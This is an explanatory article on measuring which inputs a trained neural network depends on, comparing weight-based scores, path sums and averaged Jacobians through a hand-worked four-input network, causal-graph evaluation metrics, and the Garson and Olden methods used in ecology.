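# Reading which inputs a trained neural network uses: connection weights and averaged Jacobians

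## What it means for a network to use an input

A neural network is a function with many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the outputs match known examples. People who train a network often want to know which inputs its output depends on. For example, an ecologist whose model predicts a species' abundance from a dozen habitat measurements wants to know which measurements drive the prediction, and a geneticist may have the same question about a thousand genes.

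One way to judge whether a network uses an input is to read the weights, counting the input as important if large weights lead from it towards the output. Another is to compute the derivative, which measures how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly, and average it over data. The two methods can disagree badly. Large weights can lead from an input towards the output even when changing that input has no effect on the output, and averaged derivatives can also be misleading.

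### Units, weights and activation functions

A feedforward network passes numbers from its inputs through one or more layers of hidden units to its outputs. Each hidden unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to the total. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015), in *Data-Dependent Path Normalization in Neural Networks*, draw this as a graph: units are nodes, each arrow between units carries a weight, and the bias is the weight on an arrow from an extra node whose value is always 1. With L hidden layers, the whole function is

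f(x) = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ g( … g( W⁽²⁾ g( W⁽¹⁾x + b⁽¹⁾ ) + b⁽²⁾ ) … ) + b⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾

where g is the activation function, the b's are biases, and the entry W⁽¹⁾ₕᵢ is the weight from input i to hidden unit h.

Three activation functions matter here. The ReLU, max(0, z), is flat below zero and has slope 1 above it. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises from 0 to 1 with a maximum slope of 1/4. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z), rises from −1 to 1, with slope 1 at zero and almost no slope far from it. A unit is saturated when z is on a flat part of the curve, where small changes in z leave the output almost unchanged (exactly unchanged for a ReLU below zero).

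An input is "connected" to an output if at least one path of nonzero weights leads from the input to the output. Ordinary training almost never leaves a weight at exactly zero, so in a fully connected network practically every input is connected to every output. It is therefore more useful to ask how strongly they are connected.

### Measures that read the weights

The cheapest measure is the first-layer norm, the size of the vector of weights that leave input i:

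‖W⁽¹⁾·ᵢ‖ = √( Σₕ (W⁽¹⁾ₕᵢ)² )

*Learning Sparse Nonparametric DAGs* (Zheng, Dan and colleagues, 2020) uses the norm of each input's first-layer weights to learn causal graphs. This measure ignores all later layers, which causes a problem in ReLU networks. As Neyshabur and colleagues point out, multiplying a hidden ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged. But this changes the first-layer norms, and rescaling a single unit can change which input ranks highest.

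Path products avoid this problem. For a route from input i through hidden units h and m to output k, the path product is

|W⁽¹⁾ₕᵢ| · |W⁽²⁾ₘₕ| · |W⁽³⁾ₖₘ|

and any rescaling of h or m cancels out of it. Summing over all routes looks laborious, since two hidden layers of ten units already give 100 routes between each input and each output, but matrix multiplication does the summing automatically. The result is the connectivity matrix, which Lachapelle, Brouillard and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning*, introduced for their causal-graph method GraN-DAG:

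C = |W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾| … |W⁽²⁾| |W⁽¹⁾|

The bars mean that every weight loses its sign before the multiplication, and Cₖᵢ is the sum of all path products from input i to output k. If the weights keep their signs, the same multiplication gives the signed path sum,

S = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ … W⁽²⁾ W⁽¹⁾

in which a positive route and a negative route can offset each other.

None of these measures requires data or includes the biases, although the biases help determine which units are saturated. Neyshabur and colleagues similarly point out that the sum of squared path products, a close relative of C, captures only the "potential" variability of a unit, because it leaves out the data, the effect of the activations and the dependencies between routes.

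### Measures that take derivatives

The Jacobian is the table of partial derivatives Jₖᵢ(x) = ∂fₖ/∂xᵢ at one data point x. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, write it out with the chain rule. In the notation used here,

J(x) = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ D⁽ᴸ⁾(x) W⁽ᴸ⁾ … D⁽¹⁾(x) W⁽¹⁾

where each D(x) is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of one layer's units at x. So the Jacobian is the signed path sum with every route multiplied by the slopes of the units along it. Where a unit is saturated, its slope is near zero and the routes through it drop out. Where two live routes have opposite signs, they offset each other. If every slope were 1, the Jacobian would simply be S.

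A Jacobian describes one point. The mean absolute Jacobian averages over a data distribution:

E |∂fₖ/∂xᵢ| ≈ (1/n) Σₜ |∂fₖ/∂xᵢ (x⁽ᵗ⁾)|, with the sum running over n data points

The score takes the absolute value after summing over routes but before averaging over data. Routes that cancel inside the network therefore still lower the score, but a positive slope at one data point cannot cancel a negative slope at another. Without the absolute value, f(x) = x² would score zero on data spread evenly around zero. Song and Li (2019), in *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks*, average absolute values for this reason, though they differentiate the training loss instead of the output. They also suggest multiplying the score by the input's standard deviation when inputs have different ranges, because switching an input from metres to kilometres would otherwise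 multiply its derivative by a thousand.

### What a zero proves

A zero in the connectivity matrix proves that the output does not depend on the input. The intuitive reason is that every route then contains a zero weight, so nothing about input i can reach output k. The inequality behind it is more informative. Each entry of the Jacobian is a sum over routes of weights times slopes. Dropping the signs can only make the sum larger, and replacing every slope by 1 can only make it larger again, since the slopes of all three activation functions lie between 0 and 1. Therefore, at every x,

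|Jₖᵢ(x)| ≤ Cₖᵢ

Pintore and Després use this argument to bound how sharply a network's output can change. If Cₖᵢ is zero, the derivative is zero everywhere, so the output is constant in xᵢ.

A positive Cₖᵢ is only an upper bound on the size of the derivative, which can still be zero. Lachapelle and colleagues name two ways this can happen, cancellation and saturation. In cancellation, two hidden units have identical incoming weights and biases but opposite outgoing weights, so their contributions cancel for every input, yet both add to C. In saturation, a ReLU unit receives only the outputs of other ReLU units, through negative weights and with no positive bias, so it outputs zero for every input. Even a large entry doesn't show that the derivative is nonzero, because multiplying the cancelling pair's outgoing weights by a million multiplies their share of C by a million without changing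 the function.

Small entries are more trustworthy than large ones, because the inequality implies that changing input i by some amount changes output k by at most Cₖᵢ times that amount. Thresholding means setting every entry below a chosen cut-off to zero and treating the rest as connections. If the cut-off is low relative to the scales of the input and output, discarding the small entries is fairly safe, but there is no guarantee that the remaining entries correspond to inputs the network uses.

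A signed path sum of zero does not prove that the output is independent of the input. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, which depends on x, but its signed path sum is 1 − 1 = 0. A first-layer norm of zero does prove independence. Zheng and colleagues add that if a network can compute a function without input k, a network whose first-layer weights from k are all zero can compute it too. This shows that such a network exists, but a particular trained network can still have large first-layer weights on an input that doesn't affect its output, as the cancelling pair does.

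| Measure | Computed from | What a zero shows |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer norm | First-layer weights | The output never depends on the input |
| Connectivity matrix entry | All weights, signs dropped | The output never depends on the input |
| Signed path sum | All weights, signs kept | Nothing, unless the network is linear |
| Jacobian entry | Weights, biases, one data point | The slope is zero at that point |
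| Mean absolute Jacobian | Weights, biases, a data distribution | The slope is zero at essentially every data point |

### Three meanings of "this input matters"

Much of the disagreement about importance scores comes from people asking different questions. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) sorts these questions by what it would mean for an input to be irrelevant. Three of these meanings need to be distinguished here.

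In one sense, an input is irrelevant if changing it alone never changes the function's output. This definition doesn't depend on a data distribution. A zero in C proves that the input is irrelevant, and a single pair of points that differ only in that input but give different outputs proves that it is relevant. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish irrelevance from the function being constant in that input near one point, and from its having a zero derivative at one point. Each condition implies the next, but not the reverse. For example, x² has zero slope at x = 0 but is not constant around it.

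A network can be said to use an input if its output changes with that input over the range the data cover. A network that responds to temperature only above 40 degrees does not use it in this sense if the dataset stops at 30. The mean absolute Jacobian is meant to measure this kind of use, but it samples slopes only at the data points. If the data form two clumps, and the output is flat within each clump but jumps in the gap between them, the averaged slope is close to zero. The finite-change effect, which is how far the output moves when the input goes from one realistic value to another, is nevertheless large.

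Correlated inputs make it harder to define what "over the data" means. Raskutti and colleagues give the example f = ½x₁ + ½x₂ with data in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The derivative with respect to each input is ½, but neither input ever changes without the other in the data. Whether the network uses x₁ within the range of the data then depends on whether one allows input combinations that never occur.

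A trained network can use an input that neither causes nor helps predict the target in the world, and it can leave out one that does. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) constructs a model f = x₁ − x₂, where x₂ is a copy of x₁ and neither has anything to do with the target. The model's expected squared error is 1. Replacing x₁ with random draws raises the error to 3, so the model relies on x₁ even though x₁ carries no information about the target. In another of the paper's examples, x₁ affects only how widely the target scatters around its average, so the best predictor under squared error leaves x₁ out even though x₁ and the target are related.

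A variable can also cause an outcome without helping to predict it once other variables are known. In a chain where X drives M and M drives Y, X is a cause of Y but doesn't help predict Y if M is already known. The training method can change which inputs a model uses, even when the world stays the same. For example, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares Lasso, a linear regression method that yields a sparse model, with Elastic Net, another that spreads credit across correlated inputs. Weights and derivatives both describe the trained function, so drawing conclusions about the world from them requires further assumptions about the data and about how well the model fits.

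### Causal graphs and how researchers score them

Some methods take that step and output a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Each node is a variable, an arrow from i to j means that i is a direct cause of j, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. The variables with arrows into j are its parents. Lachapelle and colleagues, like Zheng and colleagues, train one network per variable, with the other variables as inputs, and draw an arrow from i to j if the network for j appears to depend on input i. An error about dependence therefore produces a false or missing arrow. Researchers count these errors by generating data from a known graph and comparing the estimated graph with it.

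The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of arrows in an estimated graph that are missing, superfluous or reversed. It weights these mistakes equally, but Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, object that some do much more harm than others. They propose the SID, which is based on predicting the distribution of variable j after someone sets variable i to a value from outside. A standard formula makes this prediction by adjusting for the parents of i. The SID is the number of ordered pairs (i, j) for which using the parents in the estimated graph can give a wrong prediction. With p variables, it ranges from 0 to p(p − 1).

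In a five-variable example, one estimate has an extra arrow and another has a reversed one, so both have an SHD of 1. The extra arrow gives an SID of 0, because adjusting for an unnecessary parent does no harm here, whereas the reversed arrow gives an SID of 8 out of a possible 20. In general, the SID is zero exactly when the estimate contains every true arrow, however many extra ones it has, so a method that keeps far too many connections can still get a perfect score. The SID also depends on which of the two graphs is treated as the true one. Averaging the SIDs from both directions removes this asymmetry, but *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) gives three graphs for which the average violates the triangle inequality, so it is still not a proper distance.

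SHD and SID both need a finished graph, which usually requires a cut-off. Two other scores evaluate the ranking of candidate arrows without one. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen true arrow ranks above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5. The AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) summarizes what share of the accepted arrows is correct as the cut-off falls and more of the true arrows are accepted. Random guessing gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of candidate arrows that are true.

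AUROC and AUPRC differ greatly when true arrows are rare. For example, 100 variables allow 9,900 possible arrows. If 100 of these are real, and a method ranks 100 false arrows first, followed by all the real ones, its AUROC is about 0.99 but its AUPRC is only about 0.31.

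## A small network worked by hand

A network with four inputs and four hidden units is small enough to compute all of these measures by hand. Its output is

y = h₁ − h₂ + 3h₃ + h₄

and its hidden units are

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ + 5)
h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 5)
h₃ = tanh(4x₃ + 20)
h₄ = tanh(20x₄)

The inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ can take any value between −1 and 1, while x₄ can only be −1 or +1.

Over this range the function is much simpler than it looks. The sums inside h₁ and h₂ never fall below 2, so both ReLUs pass their sums on unchanged, and h₁ − h₂ = 2x₂. The sum inside h₃ lies between 16 and 24, where tanh is within 10⁻¹³ of 1. And h₄ equals x₄ to sixteen decimal places. So, for all practical purposes,

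y = 2x₂ + x₄ + 3

The network uses x₂ and x₄ and ignores x₁ and x₃. A good measure of dependence should recover that.

### Computing the measures

The output weights are (1, −1, 3, 1). Dropping all the signs and summing over routes gives the connectivity entries:

- x₁: 1·2 + 1·2 = 4
- x₂: 1·1 + 1·1 = 2
- x₃: 3·4 = 12
- x₄: 1·20 = 20

With the signs kept, the two routes from x₁ contribute +2 and −2, so its signed path sum is 0. The two routes from x₂ contribute +1 each, because the two minus signs on the route through h₂ cancel, so its sum is 2. The other two inputs have one route each, with a positive sign, so their sums are still 12 and 20.

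For the Jacobian, each route also needs the slope of the unit it passes through. Writing s₁ to s₄ for the slopes of the four hidden units at a given data point,

J = ( 2s₁ − 2s₂, s₁ + s₂, 12s₃, 20s₄ )

A ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1, so each route through a pure ReLU network is either on or off. In *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021) describe the derivative as the sum of the signed path products over the active routes that start at the input, where a route is active if every ReLU on it is active. They assume all biases are zero. In *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) allow biases by adding routes that start at the hidden units and carry a constant 1. These routes contribute to the output but not to the derivative, because no input feeds them.

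Here s₁ and s₂ are 1 throughout the range. The slope s₃ is at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, and s₄ is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ at both values of x₄. The last row of the table gives each input's largest finite-change effect between any two of its allowed values.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer norm | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4 | 20 |
| Connectivity matrix entry | 4 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| Signed path sum | 0 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
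| Mean absolute Jacobian | 0 | 2 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Largest finite-change effect | 0 | 4 | about 0 | 2 |

The input with the largest effect, x₂, ranks last by both first-layer norm and connectivity, so any cut-off on the connectivity matrix that removes x₁ or x₃ also removes x₂. Selecting inputs by mean absolute Jacobian ranks x₂ first and correctly excludes x₁ and x₃, but it wrongly excludes x₄.

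### x₁: two routes that cancel

Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises both h₁ and h₂ by 0.2. The output subtracts one from the other, so the changes cancel. The connectivity matrix adds the two routes instead, which is the cancellation problem that Lachapelle and colleagues named.

Training would rarely produce an exact cancellation, but a near one causes almost the same problem. If the weight from x₁ to h₂ were 1.9 instead of 2, the derivative would be only 0.1, while the connectivity entry would be 3.9.

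The connectivity entry for x₁ could be almost anything without changing the network's output on this range. If the weight 2 becomes 2,000 in both units and the bias 5 becomes 5,000, both sums stay positive and the difference is still 2x₂, but the entry for x₁ rises to 4,000. If a single unit, 2·ReLU(x₂ + 1), replaces the pair and 2 is subtracted from the output, the result is again 2x₂, but the entry for x₁ is zero.

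The cancellation depends on both units being active, which holds whenever x₁ is above −2 but can fail below that. With x₂ fixed at 1, the two units behave as follows:

| x₁ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −2.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At x₁ = −3, both units are off for every x₂ between −1 and 1, so the output no longer depends on x₂. At some points with x₁ between −3 and −2, only one unit is on, and the other no longer cancels the effect of x₁. At x₁ = −2.5 and x₂ = 0.8, for instance, only h₁ is active, and the derivative with respect to x₁ is 2. So x₁ is relevant in the strict sense that changing it alone can change the output, even though the network doesn't use it over the original range. Outside that range, x₁ acts as a gate that can switch off the effect of x₂.

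The mean absolute Jacobian detects this if the data cover a wide enough range. With x₁ spread evenly over [−3, 1] and x₂ independently over [−1, 1], exactly one unit is on at an eighth of the points. The score for x₁ rises from 0 to 0.25, and the score for x₂ falls from 2 to 1.75. The signed path sum for x₁ remains 0 because it doesn't depend on the data. The path sum was correct on the original range because both ReLUs are linear there.

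### x₃: a unit saturated on one side

The input x₃ reaches y through a single path, so no other path can cancel its effect. The path product is 12, but the bias of 20 keeps h₃ on the flat upper part of the tanh curve for every allowed value of x₃, so moving x₃ from −1 to 1 changes y by less than 10⁻¹³.

None of the weight-based measures includes that bias. If it were 0 instead of 20, the term 3·tanh(4x₃) would vary from about −3 to about +3, and x₃ would have a finite-change effect of 6, the largest of the four. Its mean absolute Jacobian, for data spread evenly over the range, would be about 3. Its connectivity entry would still be 12 and its first-layer norm still 4, even though x₃ is irrelevant when the bias is 20.

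Song and Li make the same objection to methods that rank inputs by connection weights. They argue that a unit's outgoing weights don't reflect its importance once the unit is saturated. This is right for h₃, but h₄ shows that the argument needs a qualification.

### x₄: a switch between two flat parts

Like h₃, the unit h₄ is saturated at every data point, but it is at −1 when x₄ is −1 and at +1 when x₄ is +1, so flipping x₄ moves the output by 2. The whole change happens between these two values of x₄, where there are no data. At x₄ = 0 the slope is 20, equal to the full connectivity entry.

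The Jacobian entries for x₃ and x₄ are practically indistinguishable. Software that computes the slope of tanh as 1 − tanh² in 32-bit arithmetic returns exactly zero for both, because tanh(16) and tanh(20) both round to 1. More data of the same kind would not help, since every new point has x₄ at −1 or +1. The hidden units' outputs do distinguish the two cases, because h₃ is the same at every data point while h₄ takes two values. Running the network twice, once with each value of x₄, shows directly whether the output depends on x₄.

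Making the switch more decisive makes the derivative worse. Let w be the weight from x₄ to h₄, which is 20 in the example:

| w | Mean absolute Jacobian | Finite-change effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.93 |
| 5 | 0.0009 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.00 |

As w increases, the effect of x₄ on the output keeps growing, but the mean absolute Jacobian for x₄ peaks at a weight of about 0.8 and then falls sharply. A network that learned to rely more on a yes/no input could therefore get a lower Jacobian score for that input. The connectivity entry, which equals w here, does increase with the effect, but at w = 20 it greatly overstates it.

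If x₄ varied continuously and evenly between −1 and 1, the average slope would be the total change divided by the width of the interval, 2/2 = 1, and the mean absolute Jacobian would detect x₄. But the score would depend mostly on a few data points, because the slope exceeds 1 only within about 0.11 of zero. Later test functions show that derivatives can also be misleading with continuous inputs.

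### Rescaling the first two units

First-layer norms also change under the rescaling of ReLU units that Neyshabur and colleagues described, and the example lets one see how much damage this can do. Multiply the incoming weights and biases of h₁ and h₂ by 0.01 and their outgoing weights by 100:

h₁ = ReLU(0.02x₁ + 0.01x₂ + 0.05)
h₂ = ReLU(0.02x₁ − 0.01x₂ + 0.05)
y = 100h₁ − 100h₂ + 3h₃ + h₄

Each of the two units now outputs a hundredth of what it did, and the output layer multiplies that by 100. The two changes cancel because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. The function is the same for all inputs, including those outside the range, so the Jacobian and the finite-change effects are the same too. The path products are also unchanged. For the route from x₂ through h₁, the product was 1·1 and is now 100·0.01.

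The first-layer norm of x₂, however, falls from 1.41 to 0.014. A cut-off of 0.3 keeps all four inputs in the original network. In the rescaled one, it drops x₂, which affects the output more than any other input, and keeps x₃, which has no effect on it. It also drops x₁, which is correct only by accident. Scaling in the other direction would raise the norm of x₂ to 141, above that of x₄. No rescaling can raise it above the norm of x₁, which is always exactly twice as large because both inputs feed the same two units and x₁ has twice the weight into each.

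Waxman, Butler and Djurić (2024) prove the general version in *DAGMA-DCE*, where they argue against cut-offs on first-layer norms in causal-graph methods. In a ReLU network, any nonzero first-layer norm for an input can be rescaled to any positive value without changing the network's function.

The units h₃ and h₄ can't be rescaled this way without changing the output. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) point out in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* that the symmetry fails for sigmoid and tanh, which don't scale in proportion to their input. Applying the same factors to h₄ would give 100·tanh(0.2x₄), and flipping x₄ would then change the output by about 39 instead of 2.

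But tanh units offer only limited protection, since tanh is nearly linear close to zero. With a first-layer weight of only 0.01, 200·tanh(0.01x₂) stays within 0.0001 of 2x₂ over the whole range. Waxman and colleagues prove that sigmoid networks can likewise combine an arbitrarily small first-layer norm with an arbitrarily large derivative. They concede that training may be unlikely to find the networks their proof constructs.

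Whether ordinary training produces lopsided ReLU units depends partly on how the weights are penalised. Deng and colleagues note that weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours a balance between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. In the example, the squared weights and bias of h₁ sum to 31 before the rescaling and to just over 10,000 after it. If the penalty covers biases too, it is smallest when each of the two units is rescaled by a factor of about 0.43, which would leave x₂ with a first-layer norm of 0.60, safely above the cut-off. A penalty on the first layer alone would favour imbalance, because shrinking the first-layer weights and enlarging the later ones would lower the penalty without worsening the fit.

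An experiment on a real network gives some idea of how much rescaling can matter, although it concerns individual weights instead of inputs. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. They then multiplied channels (the convolutional counterpart of hidden units) by factors drawn at random from 1, 128 and 4,096, and compensated in the next layer so that the function stayed the same. They deleted the smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. The rescaling could therefore affect the result only by changing which weights were deleted.

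| Share of weights deleted | By weight size, no rescaling | By weight size, after rescaling | By path products, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69.0% | 68.7% | 68.8% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| 60% | 68.2% | 57.5% | 67.9% |
| 80% | 66.5% | 15.8% | 66.0% |

The last three columns give accuracy on test images. The path-product criterion scores a weight by adding up the path products of all routes through it, and it picks the same weights with or without rescaling. But without rescaling, it did no better than weight size. The experimenters chose the extreme rescaling factors, so the drop to 15.8% shows how much rescaling can reduce accuracy under the size criterion, not how badly that criterion does on trained networks that haven't been rescaled.

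### What each measure gets right

The first-layer norm is a poor guide to which inputs this network uses. It is reliable only when it is zero, and none of the four inputs has a norm of zero.

Multiplying each entry of the connectivity matrix by the width of that input's range, which is 2 for all four inputs, gives upper bounds of 8, 4, 24 and 40 on the finite-change effects. The actual effects are 0, 4, 0 and 2, so the bound is exact for x₂ and very loose for the rest. The bounds still hold after the rescaling, and the matrix's entry for x₄ is nonzero.

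The signed path sum is exact for x₁ and x₂, which feed units that behave linearly on this range, but far off for the two inputs that feed saturated units.

The mean absolute Jacobian gives the right result for every input except x₄. It accounts for the cancellation and the one-sided saturation, gives the true slope for x₂, and doesn't depend on how the weights are scaled.

The finite-change effect is correct for all four, but it was easy to compute here because each input acts separately over the range. When inputs interact, the effect of changing one depends on the fixed values of the others. With the wider range for x₁, moving x₁ from 0 to −3 changes the output by 2 if x₂ is 1 but does not change it if x₂ is 0.

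## Ranking inputs in ecological models: Garson, Olden and partial derivatives

Ecologists began publishing neural-network models in the mid-1990s, and within a decade they disagreed about how to interpret them. The networks were small, usually with a single hidden layer, and used habitat measurements to predict things like fish abundance or where marsh birds nest. Özesmi, Özesmi and Tan argue in *Methodological Issues in Building, Training, and Testing Artificial Neural Networks*, a guide for ecologists, that modellers should not treat such networks as black boxes, because an important goal of modelling is to understand the ecosystem. The disagreement came to centre on three formulas, two based on the network's weights and one on derivatives.

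### The three formulas

In a network with one hidden layer and one output, let wₕᵢ be the weight from input i to hidden unit h, and vₕ the weight from h to the output. Garson's algorithm, which G. David Garson published in 1991, turns the path products through each hidden unit into shares and averages the shares over the H hidden units:

Gᵢ = (1/H) Σₕ ( |vₕwₕᵢ| / Σⱼ |vₕwₕⱼ| )

The scores add up to 1, so users usually report them as percentages. |vₕ| appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and leaves only first-layer weights. A hidden unit that barely affects the output therefore counts as much as the most influential one. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, a biochemistry paper, prints the formula before and after |vₕ| is cancelled.

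Other users apply the same name to a different calculation. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, a paper on processing plant biomass, computes shares from the first-layer weights alone and then multiplies them by |vₕ|, so the output weights do affect the result. The original article is hard to obtain, so most users can't settle the matter by consulting it. Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes (2021), in *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks*, note that it was unavailable and refer readers to later papers for the details.

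Olden's connection-weight method, which Julian Olden and D. A. Jackson proposed in 2002, keeps the signs and doesn't normalise:

Rᵢ = Σₕ vₕwₕᵢ

This is the signed path sum. Its sign is meant to show whether the input raises or lowers the output.

The partial-derivative method, often abbreviated PaD, adds up squared derivatives over the data:

SSDᵢ = Σₜ ( ∂f/∂xᵢ (x⁽ᵗ⁾) )²

The sum of squared derivatives differs from the mean absolute Jacobian mainly by giving more weight to points where the slope is steep. Suppose one input has a slope of 1 at all 100 data points, and another has a slope of 6 at four points and zero elsewhere. The first has the larger mean absolute derivative (1 versus 0.24), but the second has the larger sum of squares (144 versus 100). Özesmi and colleagues also recommend plotting the derivatives against the input's value, which shows where in its range the input matters.

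Applied to the four-input network worked through above, the formulas give:

| Score | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garson, output weights cancel | 33% | 17% | 25% | 25% |
| Garson, output weights kept | 22% | 11% | 50% | 17% |
| Olden | 0 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| Squared derivative, per data point | 0 | 4 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Largest finite-change effect | 0 | 4 | about 0 | 2 |

Both versions of Garson's algorithm rank x₂ last, although it affects the output most, and they rank different inputs first. Rescaling the two ReLU units as before also changes the second version's result, reducing the share of x₃ from 50% to 1.5% even though the function stays the same. Olden's method correctly gives x₁ a score of zero, but it can't detect that x₃ feeds a saturated unit.

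### Two comparisons with opposite winners

In *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (2003), Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek used a real ecological dataset to compare seven methods for ranking inputs. These were partial derivatives, Garson's weights, a "perturb" method that adds noise to one input at a time, a "profile" method that moves one input through its range while holding the others at fixed levels, and three stepwise procedures. They concluded that partial derivatives worked best and the classical stepwise procedure worst.

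This design's main weakness is that nobody knows the true importance of the inputs in a real dataset, so the comparison couldn't show which methods gave correct results, only which gave detailed or stable ones. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, raised this objection and repeated the comparison on simulated data whose relationships they had set themselves. They tested the same seven methods plus Olden's.

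Each method's score was the similarity between its ranking and the true one. Olden's method averaged 0.92, while the others, including partial derivatives, scored between 0.28 and 0.74. Olden's method was also the only one that consistently ranked all the inputs correctly. The others identified only the first few important inputs or none at all. Garson's algorithm, which ecologists used most, did worst.

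Garson's algorithm does poorly because it adds up routes that offset each other and ignores the output weights. It is less clear why signed weights beat derivatives, since the derivative contains the same signed weights and also accounts for the slopes of the units.

### How much linear data can explain

One possible explanation is that the simulated relationships were close to linear. If every hidden unit operates on a nearly straight part of its curve, with about the same slope s, the derivative with respect to input i is about s·Rᵢ at every data point. Olden's scores are then proportional to the coefficients of a linear regression. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* also treats Olden's scores as the counterpart of regression coefficients, and states that with linear activation functions one can read the contributions directly from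 the network's linear coefficients.

But linear data would explain only why Olden's method was accurate, not why partial derivatives were inaccurate. In the same situation, the sum of squared derivatives over n data points is about n·s²·Rᵢ², which ranks the inputs by the size of Rᵢ. For the two methods to differ, the trained networks must have been nonlinear somewhere, even if the simulated relationships were linear.

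Overfitting could produce such curvature. A network that has fitted some of the noise in its training data may respond to an irrelevant input with a positive slope at some points and a negative slope at others. Squaring the slopes makes all of them add to the input's importance, whereas positive and negative routes can cancel in a signed sum. The derivatives would then describe the overfitted network correctly but score badly, because the benchmark compared them with each input's importance in the simulated world. This is a conjecture, but it shows why a high score on that benchmark doesn't establish that a method describes the network correctly.

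Nonlinear relationships can be much worse for signed sums, and ecology has many of them. Suppose a species thrives at moderate temperatures and declines on either side. With x as the temperature relative to the optimum, a network can represent this as

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1)

The output falls from 1.52 at x = 0 to 0.04 at x = −3 and x = 3, so temperature matters a great deal. Olden's score is still 1 − 1 = 0. The mean absolute derivative is about 0.5 if the data are spread evenly between −3 and 3, so a derivative-based method detects the input easily.

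Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, tested Olden's method on a wider range of simulated data, with linear, nonlinear and collinear relationships. Their own method replaces one input at a time with random values and measures how much the predictions worsen. It recovered the correct order of importance on every dataset and did as well as or better than Olden's. It works with any network architecture because it doesn't use the weights.

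Özesmi and colleagues recommend always comparing a neural network with a linear model, and using the linear model if the network predicts no better. That advice weakens the practical case for Olden's method, because its scores are most trustworthy on data where an ecologist could fit a regression and read the coefficients directly.

### Testing weights against shuffled data

Olden and Jackson also proposed a randomisation test, because a raw score doesn't show whether an input matters more than chance would produce. The version in Kingston, Maier and Lambert's *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction* works as follows:

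1. Train a network on the real data and record Olden's score for each input.
2. Shuffle the target values, which destroys any relationship between them and the inputs.
3. Train a new network on the shuffled data and record the scores again.
4. Repeat the shuffling and training many times.
5. Keep an input if its original score exceeds 95% of its scores from shuffled data.
6. Remove the other inputs and repeat the procedure until every remaining input passes.

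The test also covers hidden units, for which Kingston and colleagues use a modified version of Garson's algorithm. They tried it on a simulated time series in which each value depends on three earlier ones:

xₜ = 0.3xₜ₋₁ − 0.6xₜ₋₄ − 0.5xₜ₋₉ + noise

The initial network had 15 earlier values as inputs and five hidden units. The procedure removed all 12 irrelevant inputs and all the hidden units, which is correct for a linear process. It took seven rounds with backpropagation, the standard training method, and four with a global search algorithm. The final weights were close to the true coefficients, but with no hidden units left, they were essentially regression coefficients.

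The network after the first round of the global search tells more about reading weights. It still had all 15 inputs, and two hidden units:

| | True coefficient | Final network | Network after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| xₜ₋₁ | 0.3 | 0.315 | 0.871 |
| xₜ₋₄ | −0.6 | −0.680 | −1.344 |
| xₜ₋₉ | −0.5 | −0.555 | −0.987 |
| xₜ₋₁₂ | 0 | removed | 3.498 |
| xₜ₋₁₃ | 0 | removed | 3.530 |
| Prediction error | | 0.544 | 0.542 |

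Olden's method ranked two inputs that play no part in the process as the most important in the larger network. Yet that network's error was slightly lower than the final network's, and their plotted outputs almost coincided. Kingston and colleagues conclude that the larger network had learned the wrong relationship and that the prediction error did not show this.

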